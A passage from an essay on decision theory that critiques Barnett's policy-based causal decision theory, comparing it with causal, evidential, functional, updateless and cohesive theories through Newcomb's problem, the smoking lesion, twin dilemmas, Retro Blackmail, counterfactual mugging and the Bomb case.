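POLICY does have a cause in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion makes people like smoking. Barnett draws an arrow from LESION to POLICY and another from LESION to CANCER. An intervention on POLICY removes the first arrow, so the agent's credence that she has the lesion stays the same whichever policy she considers.

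Barnett gives no figures, so this example uses Yudkowsky and Soares's values of $1,000 for smoking and $1,000,000 for avoiding cancer. If the agent thinks she has a 0.5 probability of having the lesion, her probability of cancer is 0.5 under either policy. Abstaining is then worth $500,000 and smoking $501,000, so she smokes. Smoking would be worth $1,000 more whatever probability she assigned to having the lesion.

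This is why Barnett has the agent intervene on her policy and not just condition on it. If she conditioned on being the kind of person who smokes, she would become more confident that she had the lesion and would abstain, as under EDT. PCDT therefore recommends both one-boxing and smoking, the combination Barnett wanted.

However, PCDT recommends one-boxing only if the psychologist's prediction is an effect of her policy. If he relied on a gene, as Barnett's version of the problem allows, arrows run from GENE to POLICY and from GENE to PREDICTION, but none runs from POLICY to PREDICTION. This is the structure of the smoking lesion, so PCDT recommends two-boxing, however accurate the psychologist is. If he relied on Rorschach tests, PCDT's recommendation depends on whether her way of making decisions influenced her answers or her upbringing shaped both. Barnett's graph doesn't represent this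 difference, because it always has an arrow from POLICY to PREDICTION.

### What Barnett keeps and what he changes

PCDT keeps CDT's causal graph, its rule for interventions, and its requirement that the agent hold fixed whatever does not descend from the node she sets. In Newcomb's problem, it uses exactly the same graph as CDT with the same probabilities, and changes only the node on which she intervenes. Unlike FDT, it needs no node for a logical fact and no impossible suppositions. (The full theory also has her disregard some of what she has observed, which is a separate change.)

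Changing the node from the act to the policy also changes what counts as a means. In Newcomb's problem, being a one-boxer causes the million, but leaving the thousand dollars does not, and that act considered alone is still a loss. PCDT keeps the principle that a means is worth what it causes, but it treats the policy as the means and values the act according to its policy.

Barnett reached PCDT independently of Spohn but believes that the two theories are equivalent, since both treat the agent's way of deciding as something she controls and as a common cause of the act and the prediction. He allows that they may differ over observations, which Spohn's paper does not settle. He thinks his own version is clearer because each value of POLICY specifies which act the agent performs. The values of Spohn's DECISION node are whole decision situations, each a causal model, and a further rule has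 to determine which act is rational in each.

The theories share a motivation but may not be equivalent, since they seem to differ in at least two cases. In one, the agent first thinks about the offer on Monday. Spohn's theory requires her to have decided in some sense by Friday, whereas Barnett's requires only that she had a policy.

The other case is Spohn's third smoking story, in which the desire to smoke causes cancer. Spohn recommends abstaining because he counts the desire as part of the decision. Barnett defines an agent's policy as the act each problem would lead her to choose, with her credences and utilities held fixed, so the agent's desires are not effects of her policy. PCDT should therefore recommend smoking to someone who already wants to, which seems the better verdict.

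### Whether an agent can choose her policy

A critic may object that an agent has a policy, which determines what she chooses, but does not choose the policy itself. Barnett replies that a policy is just a collection of pairs, each consisting of a decision problem and an act. If the agent is free to take one box or two, she is equally free to choose between policies that pair this problem with one-boxing and policies that pair it with two-boxing. He grants that a defender of CDT could accept this and still consider the policy's effects irrelevant.

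This reply uses "policy" in two senses. A collection of pairs is an abstract object and has no effects, so it cannot have influenced the psychologist. He was influenced by some physical state that the agent was in on Friday. Her act on Monday settles which collection of pairs is true of her, but it does not follow that she controls her state on Friday. Similarly, a runner who wins a race on Monday makes it true that on Friday she was going to win, but she does not thereby control how fit she was on Friday. Barnett's formula requires the agent to control her policy in the physical sense, and his reply shows only that she controls it in the abstract sense.

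Barnett could reply that everyone faces this difficulty, because under CDT the agent also imagines different acts, although some earlier state of her produced the act she will actually perform. But CDT removes the arrow into ACT and leaves the earlier state alone, while Barnett has to claim that the earlier state is itself among her options. His argument gives a one-boxer a way to describe the choice she thinks she has, but it will not persuade someone who thinks she has no such choice.

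### Whether the question has changed

Joyce distinguishes becoming a one-boxer from one-boxing. Given this distinction, PCDT may seem to settle what kind of agent to be, when the question was which act to perform. Barnett replies that PCDT does select an act and differs from CDT only in how it calculates the act's expected utility.

One objection to choosing a policy is that its value may give an agent no reason to perform the act it prescribes. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* argues that outside rewards for a disposition do not make the resulting acts more reasonable. In Newcomb's problem, Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes only one. Rachel wishes she had had Irene's disposition, so that the million would have been there, and had then taken both boxes against all expectation. She does not envy Irene's choice to take one box.

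Barnett's condition that the policy fixes the act excludes this combination, but the complaint returns if one relaxes the condition slightly. Suppose that a one-boxer's hand slips one time in a thousand, so that she takes both boxes, and that the psychologist predicts policies and not slips. The one-boxing policy is then worth

0.999 × 990,000 + 0.001 × 991,000 = 990,001,

which is a dollar more than before. She cannot plan to slip, because the plan would be part of her policy and he would have detected it. But when she does slip, she gains $1,000 and loses nothing, and PCDT gives her no reason to regret it.

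A defender of PCDT can answer that a slip is not an option. Anything the agent decides to do results from her policy, so her decision can never have the advantages of a slip. This answer is coherent, but a two-boxer would still disagree about how to evaluate taking both boxes. Someone who follows PCDT evaluates it as a product of her way of deciding, while a two-boxer evaluates it as an event on Monday, when it is worth $1,000 more whatever produced it.

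### Acting as if one had precommitted

An agent who follows the best policy acts as she would have committed herself to act, given the chance. Barnett does not want to say that this is always rational, and he tests PCDT on a case called Greaves' Gym, which he developed from a suggestion by his supervisor, the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

On New Year's Day, a woman can buy a year's gym membership for $600 that is worth $550 to her. If she filled in a form last year saying that she intended to join, she gets $100 off. She cannot remember whether she did, and has credence p that she did. Signing up gains her $50 if she preregistered and loses her $50 if she did not, so under CDT

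EU(signing up) = 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50.

Refusing is worth $0, so she should sign up only if p is at least 0.5. If p is 0.1, for example, she can expect to lose $40 by signing up.

But the best plan was to preregister and then sign up, for a gain of $50. If PCDT required her to play her part in the best plan, she would sign up even if she had almost certainly forgotten the form. Barnett avoids this by distinguishing her policies only by what they recommend now. That leaves two policies, signing up and refusing, and her credence that she preregistered is p under both. PCDT then gives signing up the same value as CDT does, 100p − 50.

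Barnett notes that a critic may call this division ad hoc, since one could also distinguish the policy of preregistering and signing up from the policy of signing up without having preregistered. The woman would then choose the first, and sign up whatever p was. Barnett replies that the problem itself requires the coarser division. If the woman's policy settled whether she preregistered, she could not be uncertain about it. So if she is really uncertain, she is in effect treating preregistration as independent of the policy she controls.

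But something can depend on one's policy even when one is uncertain about it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is uncertain what the psychologist predicted, yet Barnett insists that the prediction depends on her policy. Preregistering was the woman's own act, and her way of making decisions presumably influenced that act at least as much as it influences any psychologist's prediction.

Suppose, for illustration, that she thinks people who would sign up have a 0.9 probability of having preregistered, and people who would refuse have a 0.2 probability. If she is one-seventh confident that she will sign up, then p, her probability that she preregistered, is 0.9/7 + 0.2 × 6/7 = 0.3, and under CDT signing up is worth 100 × 0.3 − 50 = −$20. If her policy caused the difference between 0.9 and 0.2, signing up would be worth 100 × 0.9 − 50 = $40 under PCDT, so PCDT would recommend it.

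Whether the coarse division is justified therefore depends on why she is uncertain. If she knows that she meant to send the form, and wonders only whether it got lost in the post, her policy makes no difference to the probability of preregistration, and Barnett's equal credences are right. If she has forgotten what she decided, equal credences need a defence that he does not give. The division into two policies is harmless in itself, since the probability can still vary between them. Barnett's assumption that it does not vary makes PCDT agree with CDT.

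Barnett concludes that PCDT endorses acting as if one had precommitted only when the agent is not really uncertain about her past acts, but this cannot be quite right either. Suppose the woman clearly remembers that she never preregistered. She is no longer uncertain, but signing up would certainly lose her $50. Barnett's formula gives the right answer if p is 0, but he used that formula because she was uncertain.

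### Parfit's armed robbery

David Lewis said that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. An agent who follows PCDT can never agree with him, because if a predictor rewards a policy enough, PCDT counts that policy as rational. A case in which irrational behaviour clearly benefited the agent would therefore seem to be a counterexample to the theory. Barnett considers one such case, which Parfit published in 1984 and based on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling.

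A robber orders a man to open his safe within five minutes, or he will start to shoot the man's children. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can report his license plate. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious. But the man has a drug that will make him insane for a short time. He takes it and tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children, because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, and he is in no state to note a license plate, so the robber's best option is to flee.

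Parfit says that the man is rational to take the drug and that his acts under its influence are irrational. Barnett agrees about the drug but denies that the later acts are irrational, because they belong to the course of action with the best outcome, and PCDT recommends the whole course. He adds that the man still needs the drug because the robber, unlike Newcomb's psychologist, has no other way to detect his policy.

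Gauthier had already answered Parfit by saying that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug, knows what it does, and needs no further convincing. The man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but none of this does any good. On Gauthier's early view these acts are rational because they result from an advantageous state of mind, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

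PCDT can avoid this conclusion, although Barnett's reply does not. If the man could take the drug and leave his manuscripts alone, PCDT would recommend that policy, because it is better than one that includes burning them. If the drug leaves him no such choice, his policy no longer determines what he does, and burning the manuscripts is a side effect of the drug. PCDT does not recommend the burning in either case. Barnett is therefore wrong to say that every act under the influence of the drug is rational because it is part of the best course of action.

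He also says that the man should not record the number of the robber's car, even if the man somehow survives without needing the drug. This does not follow from his formula. The robber cannot detect the man's policy, so a policy of recording the number whenever it is safe would not affect whether the robber leaves. It would only make the police more likely to catch the robber, which the man wants. PCDT should therefore tell the man to record the number, as CDT does.

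The case is not a counterexample to PCDT either. Taking the drug causes the robber to give up, so PCDT and CDT both recommend it, and both can treat the madness as a harm worth accepting. They would disagree if the robber were as good a judge of people as Newcomb's psychologist and spared only the families of men who would never report him. Once he had driven away, CDT would recommend writing down the number, but PCDT would recommend against it, because a man whose policy was to write it down would have been shot.

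## Where and when the policy exists

A cause cannot affect what happened before it, so a theory that counts only the effects of a policy must specify when the policy began to exist. If the agent's policy began to exist on Saturday, it did not influence the prediction the psychologist made on Friday, and the agent should take the thousand dollars. The policy must also be a physical thing, because an abstract list that pairs decision problems with acts has no effects.

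### The earliest implementation

Barnett proposes that POLICY stands for the earliest physical state that represents and faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program, that is its original source code, which may be a file on a disk or a few lines on a napkin, as long as the running program descends from it. For a human, it is some collection of neurons.

He needs the word "implements" because of a difficulty Hilary Greaves pointed out to him. In a deterministic universe, the first state of the universe already settles how the agent will choose in every problem, so if POLICY stood for the earliest state that settles this, it would stand for that first state. An intervention on it would have no arrows to remove, so PCDT would assign the same values as EDT. A woman who wanted to smoke would wrongly abstain, because being a smoker and having the lesion would both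 be effects of the state she was supposed to be choosing.

Barnett answers that the first state of the universe determines the policy but does not implement it. He cites David Chalmers's account, on which a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Presumably nothing in the early universe was arranged like a decision procedure. For the same reason, an artificial agent may treat her source code as something she controls, but not the researcher who wrote it.

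The napkin fits this answer badly, though, because the writing on it describes a procedure that a machine will later carry out and does not mirror the causal structure of anything. So the theory has to cover descriptions as well as working systems, and it then matters which descriptions count.

### Twins and whiteboards

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent and her twin reason alike. Barnett thinks this leaves the problem underspecified, since his theory's answer also depends on how they came to be alike. He gives two versions of the story.

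In one example, a professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two graduate students, who never make mistakes, each build a machine that runs it. One machine is the agent and the other is her twin. The writing on the whiteboard is the earliest faithful version of the agent's procedure, so POLICY stands for the writing, and arrows run from it to both machines' acts. Whichever policy the agent supposes is on the whiteboard, both machines follow it, so she cooperates.

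In the other version, the professor only instructs the students to design an agent that uses their favourite decision theory, and they produce the same algorithm without conferring. The instruction does not implement a decision procedure, so POLICY stands for the design by the student who designed the agent, and the twin's design has a separate node. An arrow runs from the instruction to each design, but intervening on POLICY removes the arrow into POLICY. The agent therefore holds her twin's act fixed and defects, as under CDT, and her twin defects too because it runs the same program.

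FDT recommends cooperating in both versions. The two programs are identical, so the usual doubts about whether two systems compute the same function hardly arise. Those doubts also need not be a problem for *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, which proposes counting two algorithms as equivalent if somebody can build the equivalence. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that a causal reasoner facing an identical agent errs by considering impossible outcomes, in which one cooperates and the other defects.

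There is a good case for treating the independent designs differently. Their graph has the same structure as the smoking lesion case, with the professor's instruction in place of the lesion. Changing one student's design would not have changed the other's. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants that it makes sense to count the effects of an agent's own dispositions when we ask how well she fares. But he objects that FDT also credits her with whatever follows from FDT's recommending an act to anyone, as in his case of the man whose father also followed FDT. PCDT counts only the agent's own disposition and whatever descends from it.

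But this removes much of Barnett's original motivation, since the independently designed twin matches the agent's choice as reliably as any predictor. He also thinks people who favour cooperation assume that the twins share a decision function, but his own theory does not let the agent assume this when the designs are independent. A two-boxer may notice that Barnett is now giving the agent the two-boxer's usual advice, that a match she does not produce is only evidence.

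The boundary between the two versions is also less stable than the story suggests. Barnett sometimes describes POLICY as the earliest arrangement of particles that completely determines the policy. If the students can make mistakes, even one time in a million, the whiteboard no longer completely determines the policy. Read strictly, his definition would then move POLICY forward to the agent's own machine, and she would defect. He could allow a small amount of error, but he would have to say how much.

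Suppose both students took their favourite decision theory from the same page of a textbook. The page describes the procedure, and both machines descend from it, just as they might have descended from a napkin. If the early state only has to describe the procedure, POLICY stands for the page, and the twins should cooperate after all. If it also has to settle which procedure the agent will run, the page does not qualify, because the agent's student could have preferred another theory. The two definitions of the node give opposite advice in this case, and Barnett's two stories do not distinguish between them.

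An agent who does not know her own origins will usually cooperate anyway. Let c be her credence that she and her twin descend from one written algorithm. Cooperating is better by $999,000 if they do and worse by $1,000 if they do not, so it is better on average when

999,000c > 1,000(1 − c), that is, when c > 0.001.

PCDT and FDT therefore disagree only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the designs were independent, as she might well be if the duplicate is on the other side of the universe.

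### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a blackmail problem to show that a causal theory fails even if it chooses policies. They begin with a simpler case. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy artificial agent $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He can perfectly predict her actions from her source code, and he releases the virus only if he is confident she will pay. Once the virus is out, an agent who follows CDT pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus.

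Choosing a policy solves this version. The agent compares always paying with always refusing, sees that nobody would blackmail her if she always refused, and so refuses. She could also have bound herself to refuse before the researcher obtained her code.

In *Retro Blackmail*, the researcher already has the agent's original source code, as it was before she made any decisions. Before he decides whether to release the virus, she gets a chance to modify herself so that she will always refuse. He takes this chance into account when he predicts her. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent who follows CDT reasons as follows.

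1. The researcher's decision depends on what a copy of her, run from the original code, would do. Her own choice has no influence on that copy.
2. If the copy would modify itself, he will not release the virus, and it makes no difference whether she modifies herself.
3. If the copy would not modify itself, he will release the virus, and she will be better off if she is still able to pay.

She therefore leaves herself alone. Barnett gives the calculation. If p is her credence that the researcher will release the virus, then in millions of dollars

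EU(modifying herself) = −150p

EU(not modifying herself) = −100p.

If p is 1, she would even pay to avoid being modified, and Soares and Fallenstein put the price at $49 million. She also wouldn't have modified herself before the researcher acquired the code, because he was going to acquire the original version. So anyone who has that version can put her in a problem that began before she could act to prevent it.

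Soares and Fallenstein claim that an agent who uses CDT to choose policies still pays in Retro Blackmail, because even a policy chosen in the first moment of her existence comes too late to affect a copy made from her original code. They conclude that she has to vary the logical output of her algorithm, so that if she modifies herself, the copy does so too and the blackmail never happens. FDT also recommends refusing in a related case, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail. Under FDT, an agent who holds the blackmailer's letter and imagines refusing has to imagine a world in which the letter was never sent.

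Barnett replies that they have put the policy in the wrong place, because POLICY represents the original source code. Both the copy and the agent's act descend from that code, so the graph is the one for Newcomb's problem, with the copy in place of the prediction and the blackmailer in place of the opaque box. In a calculation that follows only causal arrows, a policy of paying leads the blackmailer to release the virus and costs the agent $100 million, while a policy of refusing leads him to keep it to himself and costs her nothing.

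This does show that a causal theory of policies can refuse in Retro Blackmail. It also makes the modification almost pointless. If the agent would refuse even without it, the researcher can see that in the original code, and she loses nothing either way. Barnett says that she should modify herself, but PCDT seems to leave her indifferent. (Her refusal once the virus is out also requires her to set aside what she has seen, which is a further part of his theory.)

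Barnett also calls the opposing view incoherent, because it holds that the agent's decision shows up in her original code but denies that she has any influence over that code. This charge is too strong. A person's handwriting today may be visible in a letter she wrote at school, but she cannot change the letter. Soares and Fallenstein can likewise say that the decision shows up in the code because the code produced it. They and Barnett disagree about what an agent controls, but each view is internally consistent.

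Barnett's reply also requires the original code to have already implemented PCDT, as he says. Suppose the agent began as a follower of CDT and rewrote herself to follow PCDT a week after the researcher took his copy. The earliest state that implements her present procedure then comes a week after the copy, so she has to hold the researcher's decision fixed, and the figures are again −150p and −100p. Something similar could happen to the woman whom the psychologist studied on Friday. If on Saturday a book on decision theory changed how she makes decisions, her present policy did not cause his prediction, and under PCDT she should take the bill, even if he foresaw the book's effect.

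### Fisher's critical point

Justin Fisher's revision of Gauthier's view raises the same question about dates. In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, he concedes that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to choose between his theory and CDT. He prefers his own because he thinks it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

Fisher evaluates an agent's disposition from the *critical point*, the most recent time before the choice that would have been a natural opportunity to shape her dispositions in the normal way. In Newcomb's problem he places it before she meets the predictor, so the disposition to take one box can influence the prediction and ranks best. Barnett instead looks for the earliest state that contains the policy.

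The difference shows when a long time passes between the prediction and the choice. Suppose the psychologist studied a girl of ten and offers her the thousand-dollar bill when she is forty. She has had ordinary opportunities to change throughout those thirty years, and a disposition formed at the most recent one could not have affected the prediction. Fisher can insist that the critical point must come before anybody settles what is in the box, but that would choose the date to suit a verdict that the theory was supposed to supply. Under PCDT, the question is whether the girl of ten already had the forty-year-old's way of making decisions. This is at least a question about her, though it may have no exact answer.

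A predictor who acted before the agent was born is a harder case for both. Imagine that he recorded the complete state of a deterministic world a billion years ago, worked out what she would do on Monday, and arranged for the million accordingly. People who one-box with such a predictor still get a million dollars. But the agent did not exist then, so there was no natural opportunity to shape her dispositions. If the critical point falls within her lifetime, her disposition does not affect the money, and she should take both boxes. A defender of Fisher could move the critical point back a billion years and say that the world already had tendencies that would give rise to her disposition. The agent would then be choosing among tendencies of the world at large, a result that Barnett also risked having to accept because of Greaves's difficulty.

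Barnett's theory does not allow that move, so an agent who follows PCDT takes both boxes. She would also pay a blackmailer who had predicted her by interviewing her programmer before the programmer wrote any code. For an agent who follows FDT, the date of the prediction doesn't matter. If the predictor worked out what her decision function returns, his prediction depends on that function, whether he made it last Friday or a billion years ago.

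### Genes and lesions

Barnett's definition excludes causes of the policy that came before it, such as the programmer. It is less clear how to treat causes inside the agent. A lesion that inclines her to smoke is part of her body and affects what she chooses, so one could count it as part of her policy.

If the lesion is only a cause of the agent's policy, PCDT recommends smoking. If the lesion is part of the policy, and only smokers have it, then a policy of smoking includes the lesion, so PCDT recommends abstaining. Barnett raises this problem in a footnote. He finds it intuitive that the lesion merely influences the policy, but he admits that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary".

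His definition of a policy holds the agent's credences and utilities fixed, which suggests a better answer than the one he gives. In the usual version of the case, the lesion makes people love smoking. It therefore changes the utilities that the agent's decision procedure takes as input, but not the procedure itself, which is a reason to keep the lesion out of POLICY.

This answer does not cover every lesion. Imagine a growth in the part of the brain that weighs options, which makes people give too little weight to distant harms and later kills them. The diseased cells are among the neurons that implement the agent's procedure, so by Barnett's test they seem to belong to her policy, and under PCDT she should abstain. Abstaining would gain her nothing, since the growth would still be there. One could avoid this result by drawing a finer graph in which the diseased tissue causes her way of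 choosing. But a two-boxer can redraw Newcomb's problem in the same way, so that the tissue the psychologist examined causes both his prediction and her way of choosing. The prediction would then no longer be an effect of her policy.

If the psychologist relied on a gene that is only a cause of the agent's policy, then under PCDT the agent should take the bill. But the gene might instead count as an early version of her policy, because her brain develops partly from her genes, much as a program descends from the code on a napkin, and because the values of POLICY record only her choice, which a gene can predetermine. In that case, she should refuse the bill.

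Someone might want to refuse the bill in this case, and also to smoke when a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. They could say that the psychologist's gene affects how people choose, while the smoking gene affects only what they want. But the psychologist's gene might instead make people care less about a thousand dollars. It would then affect the agent's desires and not her policy, so under PCDT she should accept the bill, even though the psychologist's forecasts would be just as accurate.

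## Whether to use what has been observed

Under policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT), an agent evaluates a policy that may have existed for years before she has to act on it. By then she has usually learned something new. A theory in which she chooses a policy must therefore specify whether she may use this information when comparing policies or must compare them as if she did not have it.

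### A coin that has already landed

Barnett tests PCDT on a problem he calls the Curious Benefactor. A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $5. If it lands heads, he gives her $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $5 had it landed tails. The coin has landed tails, and he explains all this and asks her to pay. Vladimir Nesov first published the problem in 2009 as *counterfactual mugging*.

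CDT and EDT both require the agent to condition on everything she has observed, so she gives heads a probability of 0. She would then lose $5 by paying and nothing by refusing, so she refuses under both theories.

In PCDT's graph, the coin toss comes after POLICY and before ACT. To work out what a policy of paying is worth, the agent has to put some value on the COIN node. If she uses the result she has seen, paying is worth −$5 and refusing is worth $0. If she treats the toss as still random, then

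EU(paying) = ½ × (−5) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,997.50

EU(refusing) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0.

The two calculations use the same graph and intervene on the same node. They differ only in her starting credences, which the graph does not determine. Barnett therefore adds a rule. If an event happened after the agent's policy came into existence and before her act, she should ignore what she has observed about it and treat it as random. Under this rule, she pays the $5.

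The rule does not stop her from responding to what she sees, because a policy can prescribe different acts after different observations. Let e range over the observations she might make, and let π(e) be the act that policy π prescribes after e. In most decision problems,

EU(π) = Σₑ Cr(e) · EU(π(e) | e).

Each term depends only on what the policy prescribes after one observation. So the best policy prescribes, for each observation, the act that is best given it. Someone who chooses a policy about umbrellas without looking at the weather will choose to take one when it rains, which is what CDT recommends on a rainy day.

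The formula can fail because the probability of an observation, Cr(e), depends on the policy, or because the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would do after another. In the Curious Benefactor, what the agent receives after heads depends on what she would do after tails, so the best policy prescribes an act that looks bad to someone who has seen tails.

### The hitchhiker's promise

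Barnett admits that he knows of no compelling argument for paying in the Curious Benefactor. He instead defends his rule with a case from Parfit. A woman's car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. She promises him a large reward if he takes her home, where she keeps her money. When she lies, a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away.

Once she is home, paying the reward can only cost her money, so she will not pay if she follows CDT or EDT. She knows this in the desert, so her promise to pay would be a lie. The driver would see that and leave her there.

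Barnett gives no figures, but suppose getting home is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker, the reward is $1,000, and the driver judges her correctly 99 times in 100. Then a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × 999,000 = $989,010, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000. If she ignores that she is already home, as Barnett's rule requires, she pays. So she can promise sincerely, and the driver takes her home.

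A defender of CDT may ask why being able to give such assurances should be part of instrumental rationality. Barnett answers that making and keeping the promise is the course of action that makes her life go best, and that under PCDT she can follow it without a binding device. He also mentions Michael Bratman's view that intending to do something can affect whether doing it is rational. This would explain why she should pay if the driver reads intentions, but PCDT gives the same result without adding intentions to the theory.

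### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The same issue arises in Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent, because an agent who conditions on seeing the million will take both.

Suppose the psychologist fills the second box if he predicts that the agent will take only that box when she sees the million in it. Suppose also that his predictions are right 99 times in 100. The best policy is to take one box if the million is there and both if it is not. This is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010, while always taking both boxes is worth $11,000. An agent who follows PCDT with Barnett's rule therefore takes only the second box when she sees the million in it, even though she can also see the thousand dollars in the other box.

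Someone who one-boxes when the box is opaque has a reason to do so when it is transparent too. An agent who follows EDT takes only the one box when it is opaque, but takes both when it is transparent. Suppose she can wear a blindfold, and the psychologist has already foreseen whether she will. She can expect $990,000 with the blindfold and $11,000 without it, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing what the box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of functional decision theory (FDT) that its followers never give information a negative value. This argument does not affect two-boxers, who take both boxes with or without the blindfold.

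But a weaker rule than Barnett's is enough for the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes. In both cases the agent's policy influences what she observes, since it led the driver to take her home and the psychologist to fill the box. The same is true of the virus in Retro Blackmail. Under the weaker rule, she would ignore her observations of anything her policy influences and use everything else she knows. She would pay the driver and take one transparent box, but refuse to pay the Curious Benefactor, because her policy doesn't influence how a coin lands.

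The weaker rule also seems closer to PCDT's principle that an agent should hold fixed whatever does not descend from her policy. Barnett could reply that before the toss she would have wanted to be someone who pays. That is true, and if the psychologist had not yet made his prediction, CDT would have told her at that point to bind herself to pay. But Barnett denies that it is always rational to act as if one had bound oneself, so he needs another reason to ignore how the coin landed.

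### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) gives a more general argument for acting as one would have bound oneself to act. It begins with a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. Eating a piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10 to her.

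Eve believes that taking one piece has no bearing on whether she takes the others. Whatever she does about the rest, taking this piece makes her slightly better off and cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So under both CDT and EDT she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she could take only the first hundred pieces and stay in Eden.

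Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the fault lies in Eve's inability to bind herself, not in the decision theory. Meacham rejects this defence because giving Eve the option of binding herself creates a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem would not excuse a bad result in the original. He accepts that the defence would work if no decision rule could prevent the bad result for an agent who cannot bind herself, but he shows that some rules can.

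His example is *cohesive decision theory*. For each policy π, which covers every decision problem the agent might face, she calculates

CoEU(π) = Σ_w ic(w : π) · iu(w),

where w ranges over possible worlds, iu is her initial utility function, and ic(w : π) is her initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows π. She then performs the act that the best policy prescribes for her present problem. If the colon stands for ordinary conditional probability, the theory is evidential, and if it stands for a causal supposition, the theory is causal. A second version uses her present utilities and averages over the initial credences that she now thinks she might have had.

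Eve can stop after some finite number of pieces if she uses her initial credences. An agent's initial credences also give heads a probability of ½, so an agent who uses them pays the Curious Benefactor.

Meacham prefers to use the credences the agent ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Taken literally, "initial credences" would be the first ones she ever had, and he sees no good reason to give those such importance. He also considers the complaint that she should do what seems reasonable by her current credences. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory recommends. He thinks cohesive decision theory is justified to the extent that its recommendations are intuitively correct.

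Meacham acknowledges that the theory does only partly well by that test. He lists one-boxing with transparent boxes, which the evidential version recommends, among its counterintuitive consequences. Another concerns an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even though she does not expect to follow the rest of the policy.

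Preston Greene objects to using initial credences at all. As Barnett reports the objection, someone thinking about Newcomb's problem or the twin prisoner's dilemma reasons about causes from the standpoint of an earlier time, while keeping all her evidence. Barnett adds that Meacham's theory discards what the agent knows and so leaves out things that matter to her choice, whereas PCDT uses her current credences.

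Greene seems right about the original Newcomb's problem, where the agent can one-box without ignoring anything she has seen. But when the boxes are transparent, taking an earlier point of view is not enough. The agent also has to ignore the million she sees, as Barnett's rule requires. Barnett and Meacham therefore differ in how much the agent ignores, which is everything that has happened since her policy began for Barnett and all her evidence for Meacham.

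### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) on the website LessWrong in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best according to her earlier probabilities, without conditioning on what she has observed since. A later version by Soares and Fallenstein, which Barnett discusses, uses causal graphs. Its formula for expected utility has the same form as PCDT's, but its POLICY node represents the logical output of the agent's algorithm, and some of its arrows represent logical relations. Barnett describes it as an updateless version of FDT. Like FDT, it therefore differs from PCDT on twins whose programmers worked independently and on predictors who acted before the agent existed.

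UDT and PCDT also disagree about whether to pay after some coin tosses. Suppose the psychologist uses a coin tossed a century ago and opens a sealed record of the result in front of the agent. She would still have wanted to be someone who pays, so an updateless agent pays. But the toss happened before her policy existed, so Barnett's rule does not apply, and a PCDT agent presumably conditions on the result and refuses. It is hard to see why the date of the toss should matter to someone who was willing to ignore the result in the original case.

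The psychologist could also use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd counting as tails. The digit does not come before or after anyone's policy. The agent in Barnett's theory can do any amount of calculation, so she was never uncertain about the digit and has no earlier credence of ½ to go back to. A defender of UDT who wants her to pay has to say which parts of arithmetic she should treat as unknown.

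The agent also learned of the psychologist's offer after her policy began. If she ignores that too, she has to consider other people she might have met, such as a rival who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would refuse the Curious Benefactor. Whether she should pay then depends on which of the two men seemed more likely before she had met either. Barnett avoids this by having her take the problem's description as given and treat as random only the events to which it assigns probabilities. The restriction is sensible, but he does not explain why she may use what she has learned about the psychologist but not what she has learned about the coin.

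Barnett does consider a dishonest psychologist who keeps tossing until the coin lands tails and then asks for $5. He answers that this is a different problem, in which PCDT recommends refusing. That is correct if the agent can tell the two problems apart. If she cannot, let h be her credence that the psychologist is honest. Paying is better on average when

499,997.50h > 5(1 − h),

that is, when h is above about one in 100,000. She will therefore pay nearly anyone who tells the story well.

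### The Bomb case

The main objection to ignoring observations is that only the actual world matters. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, so what she would have received after heads seems irrelevant to what she should do. Barnett quotes Gandalf from *The Lord of the Rings* to express this idea, notes that Ralph Wedgwood has based a decision theory on it, and accepts that PCDT conflicts with it. In the Curious Benefactor, an agent who follows PCDT loses only $5, but William MacAskill has devised a case in which she loses her life.

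In the Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left-hand box only if the simulation took the right-hand one. The predictor left a note saying that she had predicted "right" and so had planted the bomb. Her predictions fail once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

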